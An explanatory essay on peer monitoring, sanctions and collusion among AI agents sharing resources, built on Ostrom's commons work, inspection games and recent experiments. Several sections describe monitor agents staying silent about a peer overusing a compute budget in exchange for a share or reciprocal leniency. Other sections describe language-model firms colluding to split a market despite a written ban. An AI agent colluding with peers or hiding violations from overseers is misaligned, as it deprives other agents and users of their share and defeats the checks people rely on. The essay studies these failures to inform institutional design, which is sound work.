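# Mutual monitoring and sanctioning among AI agents, and its vulnerability to collusion

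## Shared resources and how communities police them

In mutual monitoring, AI agents that share a resource check one another's use of it, and report and penalise rule violations. An agent here is an AI system, usually a language model with access to tools, that acts over many steps towards a goal. Villages have policed pastures, forests and irrigation canals this way for centuries, and much of the theory of when peer policing works comes from studies of these villages.

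Suppose a company runs five agents on a shared budget of 100 processor-hours a day, allots 20 hours to each, and scores each agent only on its own task. An agent that takes 30 hours does better on its task, but the extra 10 hours come out of the other four agents' shares, 2.5 hours from each. All five agents have the same incentive to take more. If they all try to use 30 hours, they need 150 hours in total, jobs stall halfway, and the group gets less done than if every agent had kept to 20.

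A resource like this budget is a commons because many can use it, use depletes it, and keeping users out is hard or expensive. In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) included mainframe computers among her examples, alongside fishing grounds and bridges. Users share the machine, but an hour of processing used by one is unavailable to the others. In *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) add memory, bandwidth and cloud computing, and explain that a software agent can cheat by taking more than its allocation, contributing less than it has, or demanding more than it needs. A usage meter detects the first kind of cheating, but detecting that an agent has asked for 30 hours when 20 would be enough requires some knowledge of the job.

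A monitor is an agent whose permanent or occasional task is to check whether another agent keeps the rules. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as a fine, loss of access or reputation, or removal from the group. Collusion occurs when a monitor and the agent it checks coordinate in a way that defeats the purpose of the checking.

Ostrom used a game about two herders sharing a meadow to explain why communities might police themselves rather than rely on a central overseer. If both hold back, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns 0. A herder who overgrazes alone earns 11 and leaves the other with −1, so each does better by overgrazing whatever the other does, and both end up with 0. Suppose an agency fines overgrazing by 2. If it never errs, a herder who overgrazes alone earns 9 instead of the 10 from restraint, so both hold back. But if it judges each herder correctly only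 70% of the time, it also fines herders who hold back 30% of the time. Against a herder who holds back, restraint then earns an average of 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4, while overgrazing earns 11 − 0.7 × 2 = 9.6. Both herders therefore overgraze and, after fines, are worse off than with no agency. With these payoffs, the agency must be right more than 75% of the time for restraint to be the better choice.

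Peer enforcement would fail by the same arithmetic if peers judged badly. Ostrom argues that peers are usually better placed to judge than outside officials because they are there. In the inshore fishery of Alanya, Turkey, about 100 fishers draw lots for named fishing spots and then rotate through them daily. Anyone who sneaks onto a good spot meets the fisher who holds the right to it that day. Officials could hardly have mapped these spots without posting someone there full-time. A central agency must also hire monitors and make sure they do their work. Its workload grows with every agent and every step it has to check, whereas each agent that joins a group of peers is also a possible monitor.

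Monitoring peers takes effort and punishing them makes enemies, while the whole group shares the benefit, so each member would rather leave the job to someone else. This problem is called second-order free riding. In 1990, theorists usually predicted that it would stop groups from policing themselves, but Ostrom's fieldwork found some groups that did. Experimenters have since studied the question in the laboratory.

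### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom compared communities that had governed a commons for generations: Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese village forests, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Their rules differed greatly, so she looked for features underlying the rules and identified eight, the last of which applies only to larger systems.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
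2. Rules on taking suit local conditions and match what users must contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who check the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to the users.
5. Penalties are graduated: they depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
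7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Large systems divide these tasks among nested layers, from the single canal up to the whole river.

Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and declined to claim that any item on it was necessary for success.

### Taking turns at the water

The fourth and fifth principles are easiest to see around Valencia, in eastern Spain, where farmers have met to govern their shared canals for at least 550 years and probably close to 1,000. Rain is scarce there, so a farmer whose crop is drying out beside a running canal has an obvious reason to open his gate.

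In ordinary low-water seasons, water passes down each channel in a fixed order, generally from the head to the tail. Each farmer in turn takes as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none. A farmer who is not ready when the water arrives waits for the next round. Since nobody can tell exactly how long the farms ahead will take, a farmer whose turn is near works the fields beside the canal and watches the water. He would like to start early, while the farmer ahead of him would like to finish late. Each can see the other, and watching takes no extra effort because both have to be there anyway.

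Paid guards, called ditch-riders, patrol the canals as well. The farmers who pay the guards monitor them, and so does the syndic, the executive officer elected by each canal's farmers. The syndic must farm land on that canal and can lose the post for handling the water unfairly. A court of syndics hears disputes in public every Thursday outside the cathedral. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

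Surviving books of fines from 1443 and 1486 suggest that water theft was rare in the similarly run irrigation area of Castellón. Ostrom drew on the historian Thomas Glick's study of these books, which record 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second, more than one a day. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The accuser kept a third of the fine, so reporting paid a little. Ostrom estimated that roughly 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally. About 200 thefts were recorded, or 0.8% of those 25,000 chances. She allowed that the true figure might be four times as high, which would still mean that irrigators passed up about 97% of their chances to steal. But the estimate rests on what guards and neighbours chose to report, so it misses any theft that a guard ignored.

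The fines were tiny, "a few pennies at the most" in Glick's words, although the rules allowed far larger ones. Ostrom's explanation starts from the political scientist Margaret Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people follow a rule willingly as long as they believe that most others follow it too and that those who do not will be coerced. For such people, a small fine is enough. It stops the theft and embarrasses the thief, who also learns that the next person who tries to steal will probably be caught too, so he is not a fool to comply. A heavy fine on a farmer who stole once, to save a crop, is more likely to breed resentment. Ostrom expected penalties to rise for repeat offenders, in extreme cases to banishment.

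The same reasoning makes second-order free riding less of a problem. A farmer who watches his neighbours and catches nobody still benefits, because he learns that others are complying and that he can safely keep complying himself.

The evidence from Castellón on whether penalties rose with repeat offences is thin, because fines there varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. There is better evidence from Mula, a town in south-eastern Spain. Using data on water theft there from 1851 to 1948, Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2021), in *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, found that repeat offenders were punished more harshly than first-time offenders for the same offence. In August 1906, for example, five men took water from the main canal for their potatoes. The board heard their excuses, fined each of them two pesetas because it was their first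 offence, and warned them that the fine would be higher next time. Donna and Espín-Sánchez interpret this flexibility as a kind of insurance, because a desperate farmer could take water in a drought for a fine he could afford, while the threat of a larger fine kept him from making a habit of it.

### Do the principles hold up?

There is an obvious objection to all this. Ostrom picked her cases because they had lasted, and a feature that survivors share may be just as common among communities that collapsed. She did examine failures later in the book, but the list itself came from the survivors. They were also unusual places. The same families farmed the same plots year after year and expected their grandchildren to do so, and they differed little in wealth, skills or ethnicity. People who live like that may keep order for reasons that have little to do with guards and fines. (Whether AI agents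 meet any of these conditions is a separate question.)

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested Ostrom's design principles on a wider set of cases. They collected 91 studies published after her book and coded 77 cases, including failures, for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. They split some principles in two, which separates whether there are monitors from whom the monitors answer to. They excluded a case from the results for a principle if it lacked clear information on that principle.

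| Feature | Successes with it / without it | Failures with it / without it | Cases that fit per case that does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitors are present | 32 / 3 | 10 / 18 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to users | 27 / 2 | 1 / 8 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 / 4 | 7 / 12 | 2.3 |

Every principle had at least two supporting cases for each contrary one, and the accountability of monitors had the strongest link with success. Ten of the failed communities had monitors, but only one is recorded as having monitors who were accountable to the users.

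Two forests in Nepal suggest why. In Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and the users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people were taking too much from that forest.

The accountability result is tentative because it rests on only nine failures. Correlation also doesn't show the direction of causation. Agrawal and Chhatre, whose work Cox and colleagues discuss, found guards more often in Indian forests that were in poor condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest has deteriorated. Graduated sanctions have weaker support, with 11 of 36 cases providing evidence against them. Some critics doubt that communities with strong social ties have much need for sanctions. Frances Cleaver found that villagers in Zimbabwe's Nkayi District preferred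 to spend their time negotiating a consensus.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success, which ruled out social conflict and mistrust as well as ecological decline. The list of features was now divided into 11, and successful communities had 8.7 of them on average, compared with 4.3 for unsuccessful ones. No single feature was enough for success. Unsuccessful communities tended to lack several together: rules that fit local conditions, a fair match between what users put in and what they took out, accountable monitors, and graduated sanctions. Because it reuses earlier cases, the study is more a reanalysis than a replication, and only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information. Still, the results are evidence against borrowing one principle on its own, for instance by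 adding monitors to a group and changing nothing else.

Neither review settles whether the principles apply to large systems of strangers. Cox and colleagues thought several plausibly would, but they had studied only communities.

### The monitor who gains by silence

The Valencian arrangement works because the next farmer in line is best placed to see a theft and has a reason to report it, since every extra minute at the gate ahead keeps him waiting. Reports are much less certain when the violation doesn't hurt the watcher. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka, during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone was sneaking into the common forest to cut wood, and inspectors who saw it kept quiet because they felt sorry for their neighbours and believed that the trouble would pass. This is leniency, a monitor's tendency to under-report a peer's faults, whether or not the two coordinate. It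 seems to have done no lasting harm there, partly because the violators showed restraint.

Results were worse in several countries that nationalised village forests. The state hired too few foresters and paid them so little that they commonly took bribes to supplement their wages. A forester in that position earns more by staying silent about violations than by reporting them, and forests that villages had once protected became, in practice, open to anyone.

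The same could happen among the five agents that share a budget. One agent sees another take 30 hours, 10 more than its share. If the observer receives 5 of the extra hours, or can expect the other agent to overlook its own excess tomorrow, both do better when the observer stays silent. The other three agents bear the loss, and the monitoring record is the same as if every agent had kept to 20 hours.

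## When it pays to comply, to watch and to punish

An agent that could take 30 hours instead of its 20 has to weigh the value of the extra hours against the possible sanction. The gain from the violation is g, the sanction is s, and the chance that a monitor checks is p. We assume for now that a check always uncovers a violation and never produces a false accusation. The violator keeps g whether or not it is checked and loses s with probability p, so complying is at least as good for the agent when p × s ≥ g. If g is 4 points and s is 20, the agent complies as long as it expects a check at least one time in five.

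Checking lowers the monitor's reward by c, for example because the monitor spends time reading usage logs instead of working on its own task, and a true report adds r. If the other agent breaks a rule with probability q, the expected reward from reporting is q × r, so checking is worthwhile when q × r ≥ c. If c is 1 and r is 5, the monitor checks when it expects a violation at least one time in five. Both conditions assume that the two agents make no side deal.

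### The inspection game

The agent's best choice depends on p, which the monitor controls, and the monitor's best choice depends on q, which the agent controls. Game theorists call this an inspection game. With the numbers above, the payoffs are:

| | Monitor checks | Monitor does not check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent violates | agent −16, monitor 4 | agent 4, monitor 0 |
| Agent complies | agent 0, monitor −1 | agent 0, monitor 0 |

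None of the four cells is an equilibrium. If the monitor always checks, the agent complies. The monitor then finds no violations, so it stops checking. Once it stops, the agent breaks the rules, and the monitor has a reason to check again.

The game does have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, but in it both sides act unpredictably. The agent will alternate between violating and complying only if both have the same expected payoff. This requires p × s = g, so the monitor checks with probability p = g/s = 4/20 = 0.2. The monitor must likewise be indifferent between checking and not checking, so the agent violates with probability q = c/r = 1/5 = 0.2. At these rates a violation earns the agent 4 with probability 0.8 and −16 with probability 0.2, for an average of zero, the same as compliance. Individuals don't have to randomize,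 since the same rates arise in a large population where a fifth of the agents violate and a fifth of the monitors check.

Oddly, in the solution, the agent's gain and sanction determine how often the monitor checks, and the monitor's cost and reward determine how often the agent violates.

### What a harsher penalty changes

If the company doubled the sanction to 40 and the monitor still checked a fifth of the time, the agent would gain 4 from a violation but lose 8 on average, so it would stop violating. The monitor would then lose 1 on each check and find nothing, so it would check less. The checking rate falls to 4/40 = 0.1, where the average sanction for a violation again equals the gain. The violation rate stays at 0.2 because c and r haven't changed.

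In 1,000 rounds, agents commit 200 violations under either the old sanction or the new one. The monitor catches 40 of them under the old sanction and 20 under the new one, so anyone who judged the change by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that violations had halved.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about criminals and police. *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis 1990) concluded that under a wide range of conditions a more severe penalty has no effect on crime at equilibrium. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) got the same result from two further models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two options. Tsebelis was arguing against Gary Becker's older economic theory, in which the cheapest way to deter crime is to combine a very large penalty with very little detection. As Spengler explains, Tsebelis showed that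 Becker's conclusion holds only if the chance of detection is a given and not somebody's choice.

In this game, violations fall when checking becomes easier or better rewarded. The violation rate drops to 0.1 if better logs cut c to 0.5, or if the reward for a true report rises to 10. Reducing the temptation g doesn't lower the violation rate, because the monitor responds by checking less.

I would be wrong to read this as a law about penalties, though, since it depends on several assumptions that a designer can change.

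The most important assumption is that the monitor is free to check less often. Suppose instead that an automatic meter samples 15% of jobs regardless of what it finds. With a sanction of 20, the expected sanction for a violation is 3, less than the gain of 4, so the agent violates. With a sanction of 40, the expected sanction is 6 and the agent complies, in line with Becker's reasoning. A monitor committed to checking a quarter of the time deters violations even at the original sanction, since 0.25 × 20 = 5, which exceeds the gain. But such a monitor almost never finds a violation, so it always has a reason to skip the next check.

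The argument also treats r and s as unrelated. In medieval Castellón the accuser kept a third of the fine, so a larger fine meant a larger reward. If the monitor in the running example receives a quarter of the sanction, doubling s from 20 to 40 also doubles r from 5 to 10, and the violation rate drops to 0.1. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, a 2016 working paper on tax evasion, disputes Tsebelis's result on the grounds that the payoffs in the game are not independent of one another.

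Finally, both sides need to know the payoffs and have time to adjust. A harsher penalty reduces violations until the monitor notices that there is less to find, which may take a long time. Paying monitors more does not reduce violations in every version of the game. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, derived that it can increase them.

### Who pays for the watching

Someone has to fund the reward of 5. Without it, a monitor in the five-agent group gains only what it recovers for itself. If an hour is worth 0.4 points to whichever agent has it, the thief gains 4 points from the 10 stolen hours and each of the other four agents loses 1. If the monitor spends 1 point on a check and its report restores the hours, it gets back only the point it spent, while three agents that did nothing recover 3 points between them. Checking therefore benefits the four agents as a group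 whenever the chance of a violation is above 25%, but the monitor itself breaks even only if a violation is certain. This is second-order free riding, and it applies to punishing as much as to checking.

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated groups of 20 players. A player who broke a rule gained 3 points, and every other player lost 1. Any player who saw this could punish the offender, in which case the offender lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Strategies that scored well left more copies in the next generation. At first punishment drove rule-breaking down. But players who left the punishing to others then did better than the punishers, so the willingness to punish declined and rule-breaking came back. To prevent this, Axelrod proposed also punishing those who fail to punish.

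Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. A player who let an offence pass could now be punished too, losing 9, while the punisher again lost 2. With these numbers, an observer does better to punish an offence if the chance of being punished for ignoring it is more than 2 in 9. Rule-breaking stayed rare, provided the players started out vengeful enough.

But the player who penalises silence also loses 2, and has the same reason to leave it to somebody else. A further norm could require players to punish those who tolerate silence, but that norm would need enforcing too. Axelrod stopped the regress by assuming that a single trait, vengefulness, governed both how readily a player punished offenders and how readily it punished non-punishers. He suspected that this link was essential. *The evolution of metanorms*, which replicated and extended the simulation, broadly supported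 the original results but found that the link was not required.

The upper levels might be easier to sustain than the regress implies, because they may rarely be needed. If offences occur in 5% of rounds and observers ignore 5% of those, there is silence to punish in only 0.25% of rounds. A player who loses 2 points each time they punish it loses an average of 0.005 points a round, which even a weak motive could outweigh. But this only helps a group that is already orderly. In a group where most offences go unpunished, the players willing to punish silence would be doing it constantly.

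A monitor's silence is also harder to detect than theft. An agent that takes 10 extra hours leaves a gap in the budget, but a monitor that never checked the log leaves the same record as one that checked it and found nothing.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

If people were as self-interested as the players in these models, they would pay to punish only if they got something back. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this with a commons in the laboratory. It compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine one another, and groups that talked once and could then impose fines.

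Eight people each divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared pool whose return fell as the group put more into it. As Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, describes the set-up, self-interested players would put in 8 tokens each, 64 in total, while the group would earn most with a total of 36. In the harder version each player had 25 tokens a round, which left plenty of room to overuse the pool. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives most of the results for that version:

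| Treatment | Earnings, as % of the maximum | After fees and fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No talk, no fines | −3 | – |
| Discussion before every round | 62 | – |
| Fines without discussion | 39 | gain wiped out |
| One discussion, then fines | 85 | 69 |
| Fines and investment levels that the group chose itself | 93 | 90 |

Players paid a fee of between 5 and 20 cents to fine someone else between 10 and 80 cents, and did so more often when the fee was low and the fine was large relative to it. This fits the monitor's condition, but the total amount of punishment does not. With no agreement to enforce, players punished so much that the fees and fines wiped out everything they had gained from using the pool less. A few fines also went to the players who had used the pool least, apparently from people who had been fined themselves and guessed who was responsible.

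Talk worked surprisingly well without any enforcement. Players broke their agreements in 13% of cases, and in 5% in an easier version with 10 tokens each. They saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had cheated, but they could complain. A remark like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the offender comply again. After costs, one discussion followed by fines (69%) did only slightly better than repeated discussion alone (62%).

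The best result came from groups that chose to design their own system. Six experienced groups had the chance, and four took it. These four broke their agreements only 4% of the time, while the two that declined defected 42% of the time and earned 56% of the maximum. But the groups that agreed on rules may have been more cooperative to start with, and six groups are too few to separate that from the effect of the rules.

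Ostrom also describes a field experiment in which Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis asked Colombian villagers to decide how much time to spend harvesting a forest. In five villages the participants could talk to each other. In five others the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding it. The villagers under the imposed rule harvested more than those who could talk. An inspection rate of 1 in 16 is realistic for poor rural areas, but it deters a self-interested person only if the penalty is at least 16 times the gain. In the running example, that would mean a sanction of at least 64.

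### Paying to punish strangers

Players in Ostrom's pool met the same people round after round, so they could fine others to make them behave better later. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, set out to remove that motive. They used the standard public goods game, in which each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so it returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps everything while the others contribute everything, the free rider gets 44 and the others get 24.

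In ten of the twenty rounds, the players could then see each contribution and assign punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. Some of the 112 Zurich students played in fixed groups, and the others played in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
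| --- | --- | --- |
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups contributed everything they had, whereas without punishment 53% of the same people contributed nothing. Players who gave less were also punished more. A player in a fixed group who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to lose about two-thirds of that round's earnings, while players close to the average lost little. When players in fixed groups were punished for giving less than their full endowment, they gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2001), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary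 Contributions Mechanism*, repeated the experiment and also found a sharp rise in contributions.

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the same two economists had 240 students play in groups of four. Each token spent on punishment now took three from the target. No two players met more than once, so a punisher could not profit if the target behaved better later. Even so, 84% of the players punished somebody at least once.

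Second-order free riding should have prevented all of this. In an earlier version of the first study, Fehr and Gächter (1999) offer anger as the explanation. Free riding provoked strong negative emotions in cooperators, and more so the further the free rider fell short. In the monitor's condition, r includes the satisfaction of punishing. Fehr and Henrich call the wider tendency strong reciprocity, a willingness to repay gifts and to punish unfairness even among anonymous strangers who will not meet again. These findings are about people, so researchers have had to run the games again with language models.

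### When contributors are the ones who pay

Fehr and Gächter's design protected punishers from retaliation. Players never learned who had punished them, and the computer shuffled the order of the contributions on the screen so that nobody could track another player from one round to the next. Nikiforakis kept the basic game but let players strike back at those who had punished them. Contributions declined steadily in both fixed and reshuffled groups, about as fast as they did without punishment. The threat of retaliation raises c for a monitor, and if c rises enough, the monitor does better by not acting.

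Some players punish contributors even when nobody can retaliate directly. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the public goods game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), with fixed groups of four and the three-for-one punishment of the 2002 study. In some cities, players punished almost only those who gave less than they did, while in others they punished high contributors as heavily as low ones. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to about 6 in Athens, and in some cities the punishment of contributors cancelled the benefits of having punishment at all. Punishment of contributors was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, but a correlation across 16 groups of participants can't establish causation.

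The compliance condition at the start of this section assumed that only violators are sanctioned. If an agent that keeps the rules still has a chance f of being sanctioned, compliance is worthwhile only when (p − f) × s ≥ g. With p at 0.3 and a sanction of 20, a violator expects to lose 6, which is more than the gain of 4. But if compliant agents are sanctioned 15% of the time, they expect to lose 3, so violating adds only 3 to an agent's expected loss and is worth it for the gain of 4. Ostrom's herders were in this position when the agency judged them correctly only 70% of the time. Where f equals p, as it roughly did in the cities that punished high and low contributors alike, no sanction is large enough to make compliance worthwhile.

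## Commons rules written for software agents

Villagers can settle among themselves what counts as a fair share or a serious offence, but a program needs exact definitions of who may do what, and when. Computer scientists were writing such definitions long before language models could act as agents. They developed electronic institutions, which are explicit sets of roles, rules and penalties that software enforces based only on what agents do. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) traces current work on governing language-model agents back to these systems, including AMELI, a 2004 program that enforced an institution's rules.

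A designer can uphold a rule by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or by enforcement, which leaves them possible but relies on monitoring and sanctions. A scheduler that cuts every agent off at 20 hours makes theft from the five-agent budget impossible. But it cannot determine what a job needs, so a rule against exaggerated requests needs enforcement.

### Ostrom's principles as logic

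In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis wrote six of Ostrom's eight principles as logical rules. They left the nesting of small systems inside large ones for later. They didn't need a rule for the right to self-govern, because nothing in their simulation could overrule the group.

The rules were written in the Event Calculus, a logic in which events make facts true or false. For example, admitting an agent makes "this agent is a member" true until an exclusion makes it false. Given a list of events and their times, a program can work out each agent's roles, powers and penalties at any moment.

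The rules distinguish what an agent can physically do from what it has the institutional power to do. Any agent can take 30 hours, but only a gatekeeper can turn an applicant into a member, and an outsider's request for resources has no effect. The rules also distinguish power from permission. Under one version, the gatekeeper has the power to expel any member, but has permission only once that member's sanctions have reached a set level. An earlier expulsion would take effect but break the rules.

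A head allocates the resource, declares vote results and imposes sanctions. The head also appoints the gatekeeper and the monitor. The monitor must also be a member, in line with Ostrom's fourth principle.

Suppose agent A asks for 30 hours, receives 20 and takes 30 anyway. Monitor B reports it. The program compares 30 with 20 and raises A's offence count from 0 to 1, which allows the head to put A on sanction level 1. At any level above 0, A cannot request resources. The head can later reset the level to 0, but the offence count stays at 1, so the next violation takes A straight to level 2, where the gatekeeper may expel it. If A appeals and wins, its offence count and sanction level each drop by one.

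The head hears appeals against its own sanctions, using evidence from a monitor it appointed. Valencia's water court avoids this conflict of interest. Pitt and colleagues present the procedure as deliberately simple, and they assume that the monitor observes and reports with complete reliability. This assumption rules out false reports, leniency and collusion.

### What each rule added

Their simulation had 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a pool of up to 10,000 units, which refilled at varying rates. Half the outsiders took from it illegally. A run lasted at most 500 steps and ended early if the pool was empty or no members remained. The results below are for 100 runs of each setting and show how much the agents got from the pool, excluding what was used for monitoring. The most they could have got was 2,002 thousand units.

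| Members | Rules in force | Thousands of units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All comply | Boundaries | 597 |
| | Boundaries and allocation | 780 |
| | Boundaries, allocation and voting | 1,993 |
| Half cheat, and some make mistakes | Boundaries, allocation and voting | 765 |
| | The same plus monitoring | 1,000 |
| | The same plus graduated sanctions | 1,537 |
| | The same plus appeals | 1,581 |

When all the members complied, voting made the biggest difference. Members voted at every step to choose between a first-come queue and equal rations. Without voting, an outside party made the same choice by the same process, but only every 50 steps, so voting may have helped only because it allowed quicker changes.

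Cheats took up to 20% more than their allocation. Monitoring saved most of the pools from them, but far more members were expelled than the 50 cheats, because a single accidental excess was enough for expulsion. Graduated sanctions, which suspended members for 5, 10 and then 15 steps before expelling them, kept many more members and gave cheats a chance to reform. Appeals kept a few more members, but some deliberate cheats won theirs, and a few pools ran dry early.

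Monitoring had a price of 50 units for each member checked. Checking 10 of the 100 members therefore used up 500 units a step, about an eighth of the most that the pool could supply on average. Whether that was worth paying depended on how many members cheated, as a comparison without graduated sanctions, appeals or accidental violations shows (again in thousands of units):

| Members | No monitoring | 1% checked per step | 10% checked per step |
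| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All comply | 1,987 | 1,829 | 405 |
| Half cheat | 606 | 734 | 1,306 |

In the compliant group, heavy monitoring emptied every pool before step 150. An institution therefore needs a way to learn how honest its members are and adjust its monitoring accordingly. Pitt and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

They conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for an institution to last. This claim is too strong, because the programmers decided how many agents cheated and how sanctions changed their behavior. The resources for checks also came from the common pool, so the monitor had no reason to leave the work to others, and second-order free riding could not arise.

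The agents in this simulation voted on one setting in rules that the programmers had written. Giving agents more freedom to change the rules has risks. Pitt and Mertzani cite Peter Suber's thesis that a rule system with an unrestricted power to rewrite itself ends in paradox.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five language-model agents shared a simulated fishery for 12 rounds, and each needed seven units of fish a round to stay in the simulation. After each harvest, agents could propose laws as short Python programs, which could change only certain things, such as catch limits, penalties and membership. Software tested each law on a copy of the fishery, the agents voted, and the laws that passed ran automatically from then on.

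When fish were plentiful, 75% of runs with lawmaking reached the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of runs without it. Each condition had only 40 runs, and the difference is not statistically significant after Rehm's correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, lawmaking barely helped (2.5% against 0%).

The agents often proposed removing a member but almost never agreed to it. Proposals passed 1.6% of the time when the test run named the agent to be removed. In a replay of one such law, approval was 8% when the removal was immediate and the test run named the agent, and 55% when the removal was deferred. Removal in this game served to reduce demand as well as to punish, so the results may not carry over to expelling cheats. Still, they suggest that members may rarely carry out a threat of expulsion if they must vote against a named peer.

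### A public rulebook and an automatic referee

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, gave the agents no role in enforcement. They tested this in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, could collude. Each round, the firms decide how much of two products to make, and prices fall as their combined output rises. Both can earn more by dividing the market so that each supplies one product, but buyers then face something close to two monopolies. The firms couldn't talk to each other and were prompted to maximise long-run profit.

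The system issues the rules in a public file, the manifest, before the first round and does not change them. The manifest contains a governance graph, which lists the states a firm can be in and the allowed moves between them. A firm in good standing is Active. The penalties run from Warning to Fined to Suspended, and a fined firm can return to Active through a short-lived state called Credited.

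An ordinary program called the Oracle checks each round's public figures for signs of collusion. It looks for firms that change their output in step, outputs that stay unusually close, a firm that dominates a product, and a firm that concentrates on one product. A second program, the Controller, moves firms around the graph and can apply only the penalties in the manifest. Every action goes into an append-only log. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can tell which rules applied.

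Suppose a firm earns $1,600 a round and has put almost all its production into one product. The Oracle opens a case, and the Controller moves the firm from Active to Warning. The warning carries no fine, but both firms learn from the next prompt that this one is under review and has been advised to diversify. If the pattern continues, the firm loses 35% of its profit for the round, or $560. Further violations raise the fine to 75%, or $1,200, and then to the whole $1,600. Persistent coordination can lead to suspension, which stops the firm's production for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

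To recover, the firm spreads its output across both products. Two clean rounds earn it a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. It can't use the credit while the market is more concentrated than it would be if the two firms split sales about 77 to 23. After the fine is lowered, the firm's status changes to Credited and then to Active, with a warning that a relapse will put it back under review.

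The designers start from the compliance condition in the previous section, p × s ≥ g. Even if the Oracle caught a firm every time, a 35% fine would not deter it from dividing the market if doing so raised its profits by more than 54%, because the 65% it kept would still exceed its original profits. The designers therefore set higher rates for repeated violations.

The experiment compared this system with two alternatives, a written ban alone and no governance. For the ban, the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that decisions might be monitored. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the level expected from firms competing independently.

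| | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the mean score in all six pairings. The ban had little effect overall, and when both firms ran GPT-5 Mini, the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

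These numbers probably overstate how well the graph works. The Oracle monitored specialisation and concentration, the same measures the researchers used to score collusion, and the notices included instructions to diversify. A firm that learned to keep those figures low would look less collusive whether or not buyers got better prices. Total profits did fall by 16%, but fines account for some of that drop. No condition in the main comparison had the notices without the penalties, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from each.

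The threat of sanctions didn't prevent most violations either. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions but granting only 30 credits. In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) aim for rules that make compliance each agent's best choice whatever the others do. The system would have issued few fines if the firms had recognised from the start that compliance was their best choice.

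The Oracle cannot collude with the firms, because it follows fixed thresholds and gains nothing from what it finds. But it can detect only the patterns its designers anticipated, while a peer might notice new ones.

### Testing the model with its institution

The same models colluded severely in half the runs under one set of rules and in about one in 18 under another, so testing the models alone would have been a poor way to predict either result. In a 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue more generally that researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution", because agents that each behave well alone can still exhaust a shared codebase, database or computing budget together. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports a small market experiment with four model families, in which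 the agents' collective behaviour also differed greatly under different trading rules.

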